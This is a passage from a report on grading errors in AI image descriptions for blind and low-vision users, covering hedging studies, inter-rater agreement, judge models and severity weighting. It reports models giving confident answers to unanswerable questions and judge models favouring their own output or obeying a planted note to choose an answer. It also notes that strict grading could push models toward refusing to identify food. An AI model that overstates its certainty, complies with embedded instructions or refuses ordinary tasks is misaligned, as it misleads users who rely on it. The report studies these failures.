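| Hedged | 73.7% | 36.4% | 58.5 | 23 |
| Self-hedged | 60.1% | 50.2% | 56.6 | 32 |
| Visible board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 83.3 | 19 |

With the generic message, participants accepted wrong moves about as often as right ones. The description reduced acceptance of wrong moves by 21 percentage points, and the hedge reduced it by another 21, though the hedge's effect was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). The description worked because it gave participants something to compare with the instruction. If the Helper had asked for a pink spiral and the Worker reported placing a blue one, participants could spot the error without a hedge.

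After the hedge was added, acceptance of wrong moves fell from 57.1% to 36.4%, or 64% of its earlier level. That average includes wrong moves that carried no hedge. For the hedged wrong moves alone, acceptance fell from 59% to 34%, or 58% of its earlier level. Participants thus accepted about a third of the wrong moves that the Worker said it was unsure about, although they could have asked it to explain without penalty. Nearly half of all the moves they accepted in the hedged version were wrong.

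Even so, the hedges worked well compared with the alternatives. Participants who read them judged the moves about as well as those who could see the board, and still accepted most of the right moves. But the researchers used the correct answers to decide where to put the hedges, which no app can do.

### When the model places its own hedges

In the self-hedged version, acceptance of wrong moves was 50.2%, not significantly below the 57.1% for the description alone. The moves that carried a hedge show what went wrong:

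| Moves that the model hedged | Accepted without the hedge | Accepted with the hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Right moves | 87% | 49% |
| Wrong moves | 57% | 41% |

Participants accepted right moves 30 percentage points more often than wrong ones when there was no hedge, but only 8 points more often when there was one. The hedge made participants less likely to accept both kinds of move, especially right ones. These percentages are rough because only 13 right moves carried a hedge.

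The hedges were placed almost at random. Of the 42 hedged moves, 29 (69%) were wrong, compared with 64% of all moves in the study. On these turns, the model's stated confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing right moves from wrong ones. Across a larger set of turns it was somewhat better, with a right move getting higher confidence than a wrong one about 65% of the time. The self-hedged version therefore shows that badly placed hedges don't help, but a model whose confidence better predicted its mistakes could do better.

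Poelitz and colleagues also tested when GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 express uncertainty. All three expressed more when the instructions were vaguer, as they should. But when the researchers surrounded the right piece with similar ones, the error rate rose from 19% to 50% while the stated uncertainty barely changed. The models often chose a single look-alike with about as much confidence as they had placed in the right piece. A blind user could face the same problem with two medicine boxes from the same manufacturer. The model would be more likely to confuse them because they look alike, but would not express much more uncertainty.

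The models rarely expressed doubt without being asked. When instructed to place a piece, GPT-4.1 asked a clarifying question 3.5% of the time, GPT-5.5 6.2% and GPT-5 16.7%. They used a general hedge less than 1% of the time. GPT-5's questions were reasonably well placed, since it asked twice as often on turns where the original Worker had chosen the wrong piece (22.3% against 11.1%).

A developer could add a hedge whenever the model's uncertainty is above its median. In the puzzle, this would have hedged 57% to 68% of the wrong moves, but also 41% to 48% of the right ones. At similar rates, an app that misread 20 of 1,000 pedestrian signals would hedge about 12 of the wrong readings and more than 400 of the right ones.

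### Visual assistants that answer anyway

Similar problems appear in tests with material from blind people. In a study by Karamolegkou and colleagues, seven models scored below 18% on questions that a video couldn't answer. *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it* (Hildebrandt, 2026), a news article based on the study, quotes Anders Søgaard, a professor at the University of Copenhagen, as saying that "the most difficult questions receive the most confident answers".

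That study scored whether answers were right, not how confident they sounded, so the quote goes somewhat beyond the data. But the results show that a model that describes things well can be bad at declining questions it can't answer. The researchers wrote 294 questions of each of three types about 98 videos. LLaVA-Video did best on questions about colour, shape and number (78.2%) and worst on unanswerable ones (7.7%). A user who learns to trust this model because it describes sandals and keys correctly will trust it just as much when it invents an answer.

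Models can also decline for the wrong reason. In one example, a model correctly read the title of a book, *Dog Years*, when asked in English. When the researchers asked the same question about the same photograph in Greek, it replied that the question couldn't be answered. The photograph contained enough information, so the reply didn't indicate whether the title was legible. A blind Greek speaker would probably have taken another picture, which wouldn't have helped.

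The seven models date from 2024 and are fairly small, and the tests didn't cover navigation. Current commercial models may do better, but the low rates of clarifying questions from GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 suggest that they still don't reliably say when they are unsure.

### Comparing several descriptions

Since a single model is bad at detecting its own mistakes, some blind users run a photograph through several apps and compare the results. Chen and colleagues built a program that automates this. It collects three descriptions each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro then splits the nine descriptions into individual facts and groups those about the same thing. The user can read a combined description, such as "the chair is red, pink, or magenta", or a summary of where the models' descriptions match, where they conflict and what only some of the models included.

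Fifteen blind and low-vision people tested it on nine pictures, including a medicine bottle, a map and a bar chart. Each participant got a single description for three pictures, a plain list of all nine descriptions for another three, and the combined description and summary for the other three. They had up to four minutes per picture to point out anything unreliable, meaning false, speculative or a matter of opinion.

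| | Single description | List of nine | Combined description and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged per picture | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| False claims correctly flagged, in total | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| Sound claims wrongly flagged, in total | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Perceived reliability (1–7) | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

Participants flagged 4.9 times as many claims with the combined description and summary as with a single description. Most of the extra flags were justified, so participants weren't simply distrusting everything. This doesn't mean they became 4.9 times as good at spotting errors, because nine descriptions contain more false claims than one, and the study doesn't report what share of the errors participants caught. Chen and colleagues also chose pictures likely to make the models disagree, which gave the method a better chance of working than ordinary photographs would have.

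When participants had only one description, they gave uncertain language as the reason for 5 of the 24 claims they flagged. Taking confident language as a sign of accuracy was more dangerous. One participant considered the description of the bar chart very reliable because it contained no "perhaps" or "there may be", although the chart was among the pictures whose descriptions had the most factual errors. When participants had several descriptions, they relied on disagreements between them instead, which accounted for 112 of the 118 flags in the combined version. They sometimes flagged a true detail because only one model had mentioned it.

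The method takes time. A user who listens at 300 words a minute needs 16 seconds to hear one 80-word description and almost two and a half minutes to hear nine. Thirteen of the 15 participants said the plain list was too much to process. The summary is shorter but still too slow for a pedestrian signal. Chen and colleagues expect the same difficulty with live video.

Errors that all the models share are a more serious limitation. Suppose three models each misread the pedestrian signal in one photograph out of ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three will misread the same photograph about once in 1,000. But if glare causes every mistake, all three could misread the same 100 photographs in 1,000. The summary would then list the false "walk" among the points of agreement, which one participant said she felt "pretty secure" about. Comparing the models would make a pedestrian more confident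 in the error.

People liked the program, and 14 of the 15 preferred variations to a single description, but safeguards are often unpopular. *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (Liu, Dua and colleagues, 2026) cites research on a visual task in which people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. A developer who relies on user ratings may therefore remove the warnings that work best.

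### What a grader can assume about reliance

A grader can assume that people act on a plain statement about as often when it is false as when it is true, unless something around them contradicts it. In the generic version of the puzzle, people accepted 78% of wrong moves and 79% of right ones. Liu and colleagues also cite research in which blind people who believed an object recogniser's answers were almost as certain of the wrong ones as of the right ones.

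The evidence doesn't support a single figure for how much a hedge reduces the chance that someone acts on a description. For description D, "The pedestrian signal may be showing walk, but glare makes it hard to read", each row of the table below reduces the earlier 0.4 chance that the pedestrian acts on a plain "walk" by a different amount. The expected loss is in five-minute detours, as before.

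| Basis for the estimate | Reliance left after the hedge | Chance that the user steps off | Expected loss from D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text answers: "I'm not sure, maybe it's" (4%) against "I would answer it's" (68%) | 6% | 0.02 | 25 |
| Earlier assumption | 25% | 0.10 | 101 |
| Hedged wrong moves in the puzzle (34% against 59%) | 58% | 0.23 | 231 |
| Hedge has no effect, as with some Twitter captions | 100% | 0.40 | 401 |

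Description E, "I cannot read the signal", had an expected loss of 4, which is lower than D's in every row. A grader can therefore rank a clear refusal to read the signal above a hedged guess without knowing how well the hedge works. The order of C and D is still unsettled, because C, "A street with shops", had an expected loss of 204, which is worse than D's on the figures from text answers but slightly better on those from the puzzle.

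For errors that could seriously injure someone, graders should assume that a hedge reduces users' reliance on the description by no more than half. The puzzle is the better guide here because its participants judged a claim about objects they couldn't see. Its hedges were unusually accurate, since they appeared only on wrong moves. Its participants were also sighted, and Chen and colleagues cite research showing that blind users find AI answers to visual questions plausible more often than sighted evaluators do. Real danger could instead lower reliance, because people check more carefully when more is at stake.

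The grader should also lower the penalty for hedged errors only if the model hedges its false signal readings more often than its true ones. Otherwise, it should penalize hedged errors as much as confident ones.

MacLeod and colleagues asked people about tweets, Chen and colleagues asked them to find doubtful claims, and the puzzle participants only said what they would do next. None of these experiments observed anyone crossing a road, taking a tablet or walking around an obstacle. Researchers could measure reliance more directly at a crossing closed to traffic. They could give blind pedestrians a plain reading of the signal, a hedged reading or a refusal to read it, make some of the readings wrong, and record who steps off the kerb, waits or asks for help.

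## Who assigns the grades and how far they agree

Two graders can give the same false report of a "walk" signal different grades because one imagines a quiet side street and the other a main road. A written procedure removes many of these differences.

### From a description to a set of grades

For description A of the crossing, a grader would take these steps:

1. Write down the user's task, which here is crossing the road to reach a shop.
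2. Before reading the description, list the facts in the photograph that matter for this task. These are the "stop" signal and the scooter on the kerb ramp.
3. Split the description into separate claims. Description A makes three: the signal shows walk, a scooter is blocking the ramp, and the shop has a blue awning.
4. Mark each claim as true, false or impossible to tell from the photograph. The first is false.
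5. Compare the description with the list from step 2 and note any omissions. Description A has none.
6. Grade each false claim and each omission, using written examples.
7. Compare the results with those of a second grader who has worked alone, and resolve the differences.

Graders need to know the user's task to tell which omissions matter. In *Guiding Multimodal Large Language Models with Blind and Low Vision People* (2025), researchers compared two kinds of description of each photograph. They hid the user's question about the photograph from the models but saw it themselves, and judged the descriptions mainly by whether they answered that question.

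Steps 4 and 5 can penalise the same mistake twice, once for saying "walk" and once for leaving out "stop". *PoSh* (2025) gives annotators the image and a correct description, and asks them to grade mistakes and missing details separately. It prevents double counting by instructing them to look for missing details only after mentally correcting the mistakes, so a false "walk" counts once.

The written examples in step 6 are called anchors. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) worked with clinicians on a set of these for chest X-ray reports in *ReEvalMed*. Reporting a 3 cm mass as 8 cm is a significant error. Reporting that a breathing tube ends within 0.9 cm of the fork in the windpipe, instead of within 1 cm, is an insignificant one. A similar scale for streets, measuring consequence and not distance from the image, could start like this:

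| Grade | Worst credible outcome if the user acts on the description | Example at the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | delay or a wrong impression | blue awning described as green |
| 2 | minor injury or a loss the user can recover from | scooter on the ramp left out |
| 3 | serious injury or death | false "walk" |

Graders should practise on shared examples before they divide up the work. In the study that used real questions, three researchers independently labelled the same 30 of the 92 test entries, and two of them or their colleagues then labelled the other 62. Grading by hand is slow but possible on a fairly large scale. Garg and colleagues checked 7,436 product captions by hand for accuracy and completeness, because a caption can get a good automatic similarity score even when an important detail is wrong.

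### Measuring agreement

If 90% of errors are trivial, two graders who call nearly everything trivial will agree most of the time without exercising any judgement. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 1 when two graders always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would produce. Plain kappa treats every disagreement equally, but weighted kappa counts a disagreement between grades 1 and 3 as worse than one between grades 1 and 2:

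$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,E_{ij}}$$

*O* is the number of errors that the first grader put in grade *i* and the second in grade *j*. *E* is the number expected if both had assigned grades at random, each using every grade as often as they actually did. The simplest weight *w* is the number of steps between the two grades.

Suppose two pairs of graders each grade 100 errors, and each grader puts 60 in grade 1, 36 in grade 2 and 4 in grade 3.

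| Grades given | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Both grade 1 | 56 | 53 |
| Both grade 2 | 29 | 29 |
| Both grade 3 | 1 | 4 |
| One grade 1, the other grade 2 | 8 | 14 |
| One grade 2, the other grade 3 | 6 | 0 |
| One grade 1, the other grade 3 | 0 | 0 |

Each pair disagrees 14 times, always by one step, so the numerator is 14. Random grading would produce about 43.2 disagreements between grades 1 and 2, 2.9 between grades 2 and 3, and 4.8 between grades 1 and 3, which count double. The denominator is therefore 43.2 + 2.9 + 9.6 = 55.7, and weighted kappa is 1 − 14/55.7 = 0.75 for both pairs.

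Both pairs have a kappa of 0.75, which most researchers would accept as good agreement. The first pair agreed on only one of the seven errors that either grader had put in grade 3 (potentially fatal), while the second pair agreed on all of theirs. Kappa doesn't reflect this difference because grade 3 is so rare that it hardly affects the total.

An evaluation should therefore also report, for each grade, how many errors at least one grader gave that grade and how many of those both did. It needs enough serious errors for this figure to be reliable. The second pair agreed on all four of theirs, but that could easily happen with a true agreement rate of about 50%. Real false "walks" may be rare, so testers can add some to correct descriptions and mix them with harmless changes, without telling the graders which are which.

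### What each grader can know

| Grader | Can judge well | Needs help with |
|---|---|---|
| Blind user | what they would do after hearing the description, and what it could cost them | what the photograph really shows |
| Mobility instructor, who teaches blind people to travel | which errors a cane, a guide dog or training would reveal in time | the abilities of this particular user |
| Clinician | the effects of a wrong dose or a missed finding | how someone at home would use the description |
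| Crowd worker | what is visible in the photograph | which details matter to a blind person |
| Judge model | thousands of descriptions, all by the same written rules | a reliable account of the photograph and the user's situation |

Blind users and sighted annotators can each judge things the other group can't easily judge, so *Mind The Gap (MTG-AD)* (2026), a study of audio descriptions for video, divided the grading between them. Sighted raters checked the descriptions against the picture, and blind and low-vision listeners judged whether the descriptions worked without it. An automated score for descriptiveness correlated fairly well with the listeners' ratings (0.58), but the automated accuracy score did not correlate clearly with their accuracy ratings (0.24, with only 28 judgements). The automated score could be at fault, but listeners who can't see the video also have little basis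 for rating accuracy.

The two groups can grade severity in sequence. A sighted person first establishes that the signal showed stop. A blind pedestrian then hears the description and the correction, and says what they would have done and what could have happened. This gives the pedestrian the missing fact without asking the sighted person to imagine crossing a road blind.

Low-vision people may be able to do part of the checking themselves. In *Focus Where It Counts* (2026), four low-vision participants picked the three most important objects in each photograph, and their choices agreed well with a model's (kappa 0.70). But only one participant judged each of the 120 photographs, so the study can't show whether low-vision people agree with each other. The participants also had a list of candidate objects and a description written by GPT-5, which may have influenced their choices.

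Crowd workers are easy to recruit but can be careless. *Toward Scalable Audio Description Quality Control* (2026) lists inattentive workers, bots and inconsistent answers among the known problems. Planted errors can also help identify careless workers, because someone who accepts an obviously false "walk" probably isn't looking at the photographs.

None of the grading studies in this section used mobility instructors. These instructors would be well placed to settle disputes about street descriptions because they have watched many people recover from mistakes and some fail to recover.

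### When disabled graders disagree

Disabled people don't all judge harm the same way. In *DisaBench*, Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) of Microsoft asked four people with experience of disability (mobility, neurodiversity, mental health and low vision) to rate 175 questions that could lead a text model to give a harmful answer. In one case, when asked how a blind person can cook an egg, a model gave instructions to touch the hot pan.

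The annotators ranked the categories of harm in almost the same order (a correlation of 0.99) but differed on how severe each was. One annotator's median rating was 2 out of 5 and another's was 4. The annotators agreed moderately on three kinds of severity, with scores of 0.43 to 0.56 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works with more than two graders. Each annotator gave the highest ratings to categories closely related to their own disability.

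They agreed even less on the models' answers. Two annotators labelled each of 525 answers as harmful or safe, with an average kappa of 0.31. Agreement was among the highest for physical harm and lowest for pity (0.09). This is encouraging for grading false "walks" but much less so for grading demeaning descriptions of people. Disagreement about those may come from differences in values that better instructions wouldn't remove.

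A fifth rater settled the 143 disputed answers and labelled 57 of them harmful. This raised the rate of harmful answers from 17.5% of those the annotators agreed on to 23.6% of all answers. The fifth rater had experience testing AI systems for failures but no experience of living with a disability. Kim, Tanase and Mallon report that this rater flagged fewer subtle harms than annotators whose experience matched the category. The choice of tie-breaker can therefore change a model's result.

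For street descriptions, the person who breaks a tie between graders should know about the consequence in dispute, and the published data should keep the original grades. If two graders disagree about whether an error could kill someone, averaging their grades to 2 would hide the most important disagreement in the data.

### VIABLE: judging the judges

Human grading is too slow to repeat for every new version of a model, so developers increasingly use judge models. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) built *VIABLE* to test whether such judges work for descriptions aimed at blind and low-vision people. It sorts failures into twelve types:

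| Group | Failure types |
|---|---|
| Perception | wrong object or attribute; wrong position; misread text or missed detail; omission of critical evidence |
| Cognition | missing or misordered steps; unjustified inference; internal contradiction |
| Action | safety violation; guidance the user can't act on; failure to ask for clarification |
| Interaction | redundant output; truncated output |

A safety violation is advice that poses a physical risk or leaves out a necessary warning. An unjustified inference presents speculation as fact. A model fails to ask for clarification when it gives a definite answer about a blurred or ambiguous scene instead of asking a question or suggesting another picture.

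The data in *VIABLE* come from 10,595 questions and answers about video clips of outdoor walks, indoor scenes and hands manipulating objects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote correct answers to include one or two failures. Judges then saw the images, the question and the faulty answer, but not the correct one. They had to name at most two failures, "most severe first", or report none. Including further tests for bias and stability, the dataset contains 312,365 items.

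Seven judges took the test. The last row below gives the scores expected from naming two of the twelve types at random.

| Judge | Named the single planted failure | Named both of two | Named at least one of two | Same verdict in three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.6% | 20.6% | 78.9% | 65.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.9% | 15.0% | 68.7% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, the best open model | 24.6% | 3.7% | 46.9% | 87.6% |
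| Random choice | 16.7% | 1.5% | 31.8% | – |

The best open judge did only slightly better than chance on single failures. Even GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had trouble with omissions, contradictions and failures to ask for clarification. An evaluation that relied on these models would be weakest on descriptions like C, "A street with shops".

These scores probably understate how often judges notice that something is wrong, because judges get credit only for choosing the right label. For example, one of the planted safety violations falsely states that a path is safe. A judge could reasonably label that an unjustified inference, but would get no credit for it. In a separate test, GPT-5.4 compared correct answers with their faulty versions and picked the correct one in both presentation orders 65% of the time.

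Judges also preferred their own writing. GPT-5.4 chose its own answer over the reference answer in 94% of pairs. Some of its answers may have been better, but a developer still shouldn't let a model grade itself. Some open judges favoured longer answers. When a note asked the evaluator to pick the faulty answer, the open judges complied in 34% to 60% of cases and the two commercial judges in 8% to 9%.

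*VIABLE* uses planted failures as its answer key, so it doesn't measure how well judges match people. Two of the researchers checked 200 samples and found the intended failure in 94.8% of them, agreeing with each other at a kappa of 0.849. In a small pilot, two blind or low-vision people compared answers that a model had revised using feedback from either an ordinary judge or an improved one. They preferred the answers revised with the improved judge's feedback in 67.5% of 40 comparisons. They rated qualities such as clarity and helpfulness, and were not asked to verify the visual content.

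### What a limit of two leaves out

Limiting judges to two failures prevents them from getting a perfect score by listing all twelve types every time. Two is enough to name every planted failure, since no answer contains more than two.

Real descriptions can contain more than two errors. One with five can look the same as one with two, so a developer who fixed three of the five might see no improvement. One mistake can also fill both places. A false "walk", for example, is a wrong attribute and arguably a safety violation. If the same description left out the scooter, the judge would have no place left to report it.

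The limit does least damage when judges rank severity correctly, but *VIABLE* doesn't test whether they do. It asks judges to list the worst failure first, but the scoring ignores the order, and the planted failures have no severity grades to compare it with. The improved judge that Zhao and colleagues propose picks the two failures it is most confident about, which may not be the two most serious. It could report an obviously repetitive sentence and leave out a suspected false "walk". A judge used for severity grading should list every error, grade each one, and record its failure type separately.

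### Finding an error and grading it

Studies of radiology reports test severity grading directly. *ReEvalMed* provides 400 pairs of reports, each with a correct report and an altered one. Half of the pairs contain clinically significant errors, and the other half contain only harmless differences. In *Beyond Scalar Scores*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) had eight judge models find the differences and grade them, either in one pass or in two. A judge that graded every difference as significant would score 100% on the first half and 0% on the second.

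| Judge | Significant errors recognised, one pass | Harmless differences tolerated, one pass | Significant errors recognised, two passes | Harmless differences tolerated, two passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.5% | 42.5% | 95.0% | 69.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.5% | 84.0% | 98.0% | 51.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.0% | 57.5% | 65.0% | 79.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.5% | 8.0% | 95.5% | 9.0% |

Most judges caught the significant errors but also graded harmless differences as serious. In the crossing example, such a judge would grade the green awning the same as the false "walk", making the severity scale no better than an error count. Splitting the work into two passes helped GPT-5.1 but made Claude Sonnet 4.5 much worse at tolerating harmless differences.

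On these pairs, grading errors appears harder than finding them. However, the judges had a correct report to compare with, and most of the altered reports differed from it in only one respect. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues, 2026) examined more complicated cases. Most judges reported too many errors when radiologists had found fewer than six, and too few when radiologists had found more. When the researchers planted up to three errors in a report, judges found most of the invented findings but undercounted missing findings if there was more than one. More reasoning often didn't help. Claude Opus's correlation with the expert scores fell from 0.45 at a low reasoning setting to 0.20 at a high one.

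The two studies also reached different results on CRIMSON, which had done well in its makers' tests. Lu and colleagues found it the best-balanced of 11 scoring methods at separating significant from harmless differences. Bologna and colleagues found that its scores had correlations of only 0.20 to 0.30 with radiologists' judgements. They ran CRIMSON with different judge models and included many scans other than chest X-rays, but it did poorly on their chest X-rays too. Success on one set of reports is therefore weak evidence that a judge will work on another, let alone on descriptions of street scenes.

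Radiologists also find grading difficult. *RadMatch* (2026) planted errors that were meant to be clinically significant, but radiologists graded 71% of the hallucinations as insignificant. People therefore need to grade a planted error before it can be used to test a judge's grading. Radiologists can also agree poorly with each other. In an older set of reports that Li, Li and colleagues reanalysed, the correlations between six radiologists' error counts ranged from 0.12 to 0.55 for significant errors and from −0.06 to 0.32 for insignificant ones, depending on the type of error.

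When the reference is correct and there are few errors, grading the errors seems harder than finding them. Finding them also becomes a serious problem when there are several omissions or only an image to check against. People can make both steps easier for a judge of street descriptions by giving it a list of the relevant facts, with a grade already set for each likely error. For a pedestrian signal, for example, the judge then only has to check whether the description gives it as "walk" or "stop" or leaves it out, and look up the grade. Nobody can list every error beforehand, so people still have to review the unexpected ones.

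### Whose harm to assume

Even careful graders will disagree if they have different users in mind. They can assume a typical user, the most exposed user or the actual one, and the choice affects some errors much more than others:

| Error | Typical user | Most exposed user | Actual user |
|---|---|---|---|
| False "walk" | 3 | 3 | 3, unless an audible signal would reveal it |
| Scooter left out | 1, if most users have a cane or a guide dog | 2 | 1 or 2, depending on their aids |
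| Peaches described as pears | 1 | 3 | 3 with a peach allergy, otherwise 1 |
| Wrong awning colour | 1 | 1 | usually 1 |

Assuming a typical user keeps grades comparable between tests and stops rare circumstances from dominating them, but it can give a poor estimate of the total harm. In the earlier worked example, a false "walk" was as harmful as 400 detours for pedestrians who noticed half of such errors, and as harmful as 8 for those who noticed 99 in 100. If 95 out of 100 users are in the careful group, the typical user's expected harm is equivalent to 8 detours, but the average over all users is 27.6 because the other five bear more than 70% of the harm.

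*Safe for Whom?* (2025) found a similar problem with judge models that graded the safety of language models' answers. Judges given the user's circumstances gave lower safety scores than judges without that information, especially when the user was highly vulnerable. When the questions included details that users might realistically mention, the answers improved slightly for highly vulnerable users, but not enough to close the gap.

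Grading for the most exposed user protects people whom grading for the average user would overlook, such as a pedestrian who can't hear the traffic. Taken literally, though, this rule makes nearly every food mix-up severe, because almost any food can cause an allergic reaction in someone. It would also push developers towards models that refuse to identify food at all. Evaluators should therefore grade for the most exposed user who could realistically be expected to use the app, and describe that person in the evaluation.

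A grade is most accurate when it is based on the harm to the actual user, and an investigation of a real incident should grade this way. In a test on stored photographs, the actual user is often unknown, and finding out may mean asking about allergies, medicines or eyesight. A model can't take an unmentioned allergy into account, which may excuse its error but doesn't lower the severity grade, because the grade measures harm rather than blame.

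For a published comparison of models, graders should give each error two grades, one based on a description of a typical user and the other on a description of a user more exposed to harm. If the grades match, as they do for the false "walk", the choice of user doesn't affect the grade. If they differ, as they do for the peaches, the model should ask about allergies or warn that it may have confused the fruit, and testers can check whether it does.

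## Combining graded errors into a verdict on a model

Suppose two models each describe 100 street scenes. Model X makes 20 minor errors, such as wrong awning colours, and no severe ones. Model Y makes 5 minor errors and 1 severe one, a false "walk" signal. Which model scores better depends on the severity weight, which is how much a severe error counts in the score.

| Weight of a severe error | Model X | Model Y | Better model |
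|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 5 + 5 = 10 | Y |
| 15 | 20 | 5 + 15 = 20 | tie |
| 25 | 20 | 5 + 25 = 30 | X |

Y makes 15 fewer minor errors than X but one more severe error, so X is better if a severe error is more than 15 times as harmful as a minor one. Readers can choose between the models by judging whether one false "walk" is worse than 15 wrong awnings, without knowing the exact weight. In the earlier worked example, a false "walk" was thousands of times as harmful as a wrong awning, so X is the better choice on those assumptions.

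### What the grades leave open

The grades alone can't determine how much weight each error should get. Like the FMEA scores described earlier, they give an order but don't show how much worse one grade is than the next, so weights of 1, 2 and 3 fit them as well as weights of 1, 100 and 10,000.

Sometimes the order is enough. Let *N*<sub>1+</sub> be the number of errors of any grade, *N*<sub>2+</sub> the number of grade 2 or higher, and *N*<sub>3+</sub> the number of grade 3. With weights *w*<sub>1</sub>, *w*<sub>2</sub> and *w*<sub>3</sub>, the weighted sum is

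$$w_1 N_{1+} + (w_2 - w_1)\,N_{2+} + (w_3 - w_2)\,N_{3+}$$

If the weights rise with the grade, both differences are positive, so a model that is no worse on any of the three counts and better on grade 3 wins under every such set of weights.

| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Errors of any grade | 10 | 10 |
| Grade 2 or higher | 2 | 5 |
| Grade 3 | 0 | 1 |

P makes 8 grade 1 errors and Q makes 5, but P still ranks above Q whatever the weights. X and Y fail this test because X makes more errors in total and Y makes more severe ones. Evaluators should run this check first because it can make an argument about weights unnecessary.

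### Where weights could come from

One source of weights is the money values that transport planners put on deaths, injuries and delays when they decide which junctions to rebuild. An evaluator could borrow the ratios between these values. But they apply to injuries rather than to errors that might cause them, so to weight a false "walk", an evaluator would also need to know how often that error leads to an injury, which nobody has measured.

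Users could also state the trade-off themselves. A researcher could ask blind pedestrians how many wrong shop descriptions they would put up with to avoid one false report of a "walk" signal. This gives the choice to the people who bear the harm, though their answers may depend on how the researcher words the question, and some will refuse to name a number.

Experts usually pick the weights. A well-documented precedent from translation is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a 2014 framework in which evaluators mark each error and grade its severity. *Preliminary Stage*, a guide to MQM, gives default multipliers of 0 for neutral remarks, 1 for minor errors, 5 for major ones and 25 for the top grade. *LQM* (2026) uses the same weights for real errors, while *Unify word-level and span-level tasks* (2023) describes a version in which a critical error has a weight of 10. *Evaluation of translation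 assignments* (2024), from the European Parliament's Directorate-General for Translation, sets multipliers of 50, 150 and 1,500, a ratio of 1 to 3 to 30.

Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, dropped the critical grade because they expected translators to disagree about it in general-purpose texts. They tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5, which best balanced keeping the ranking stable with telling systems apart. This is a sensible way to set weights for ranking translation systems, but it doesn't take into account how much harm an error could cause.

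Applied to X and Y, with the severe error placed in the top ordinary grade of each scheme, these weights give opposite verdicts:

| Weights | Minor | Major | Critical | X | Y | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MQM defaults, *LQM* | 1 | 5 | 25 | 20 | 30 | X |
| *Unify word-level and span-level tasks* | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 15 | Y |
| Directorate-General for Translation | 1 | 3 | 30 | 20 | 35 | X |
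| Freitag and colleagues | 1 | 5 | – | 20 | 10 | Y |

The choice of weights can affect how real systems rank too. In the English–German results of Freitag and colleagues, eTranslation had 2.33 penalty points per segment and Tencent's system had 2.35. Tencent's made slightly fewer major errors and slightly more minor ones, so the two would tie if a major error counted for about 10 points instead of 5. The best human translation, however, had the lowest penalties for both major and minor errors, so it would have ranked first however the two were weighted.

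The translation formulas also divide the penalty by the length of the text. In the Parliament's scheme, a critical error of a type with weight 1 removes all 100 points from a sample of 1,500 characters, but only 10 from a sample ten times as long. The penalty for a false "walk" would likewise shrink in a longer description, as it does when severity is averaged over sentences, so evaluators should divide by the number of descriptions instead.

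### Weighting the question instead of the error

In *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) account for harm in the score by weighting the questions. Their test set has 2,170 image-question pairs. Fuzzing means automatically altering these pairs to provoke mistakes, for example by adding irrelevant text or visual distractions.

Annotators gave each question a risk level *r* from 1 to 5 for the potential harm of a wrong answer, and reviewers double-checked their work. A question about the colour of a car, for example, has level 1. If *M*(*x*) is the hallucination score for question *x*, from 0 to 1, the risk-aware score is

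$$M_{\text{risk}} = \frac{\sum_x r_x\,M(x)}{\sum_x r_x}$$

Suppose 90 of 100 questions are about awnings, at level 1, and 10 are about signals, at level 5. The levels add up to 140. Model X gets 20 awnings wrong, for an error score of 20/140, or 14%. Model Y gets 5 awnings and 1 signal wrong, for an error score of 10/140, or 7%. Without the weights, the scores would be 20% and 6%. Weighting narrows Y's lead but can't reverse it, because the highest level counts only five times as much as the lowest. Y would rank below X only if a signal error counted more than 15 times as much as an awning error.

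The formula also treats the levels as numerical quantities, so a level 4 question counts exactly twice as much as a level 2 question. Because the level is assigned to the question rather than to the wrong answer, a false "walk" and a false "stop" count the same.

Zhou and colleagues report how the weighting changed the agreement between their four metrics and human annotators, measured by kappa:

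| Metric | Unweighted | Risk-weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer hallucinates at all | 0.477 | 0.471 |
| Share of unsupported claims, checked mostly by rules | 0.338 | 0.337 |
| Share of unsupported claims, checked mostly by a judge model | 0.287 | 0.260 |
| Overall severity, graded by a judge model | 0.553 | 0.582 |

They conclude that risk weighting improves alignment with human judgement, but kappa rose for only one of the four metrics, and only slightly. Higher agreement also wouldn't show that the levels match real harm. Their tables compare models by unweighted scores, so they don't show whether the weights would change any model's rank.

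### Limits that an average cannot offset

A weighted sum lets a model make up for a false "walk" by getting more awnings right. There are three main alternatives:

| Method | Result for X and Y | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Y wins below a weight of 15, X above it | minor successes can offset a severe error |
| Separate rate for each grade | X is better on severe errors, Y on minor ones | gives no overall ranking |
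| Limit of one severe error per 1,000 descriptions | 100 descriptions are too few to decide | ignores differences between models that pass |
| Grade of the worst error | X wins | depends on the number of images |

*Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) shows how a limit on critical errors can change a verdict. The study graded AI translations of works by the ancient Greek physician Galen, first by score alone and then with the rule that any critical error means failure. Six translations scored between 87 and 94, a low pass, but failed under the second rule. The paper notes that readers who can't check the Greek are especially exposed to such errors. A blind pedestrian who can't check a traffic signal is in a similar position.

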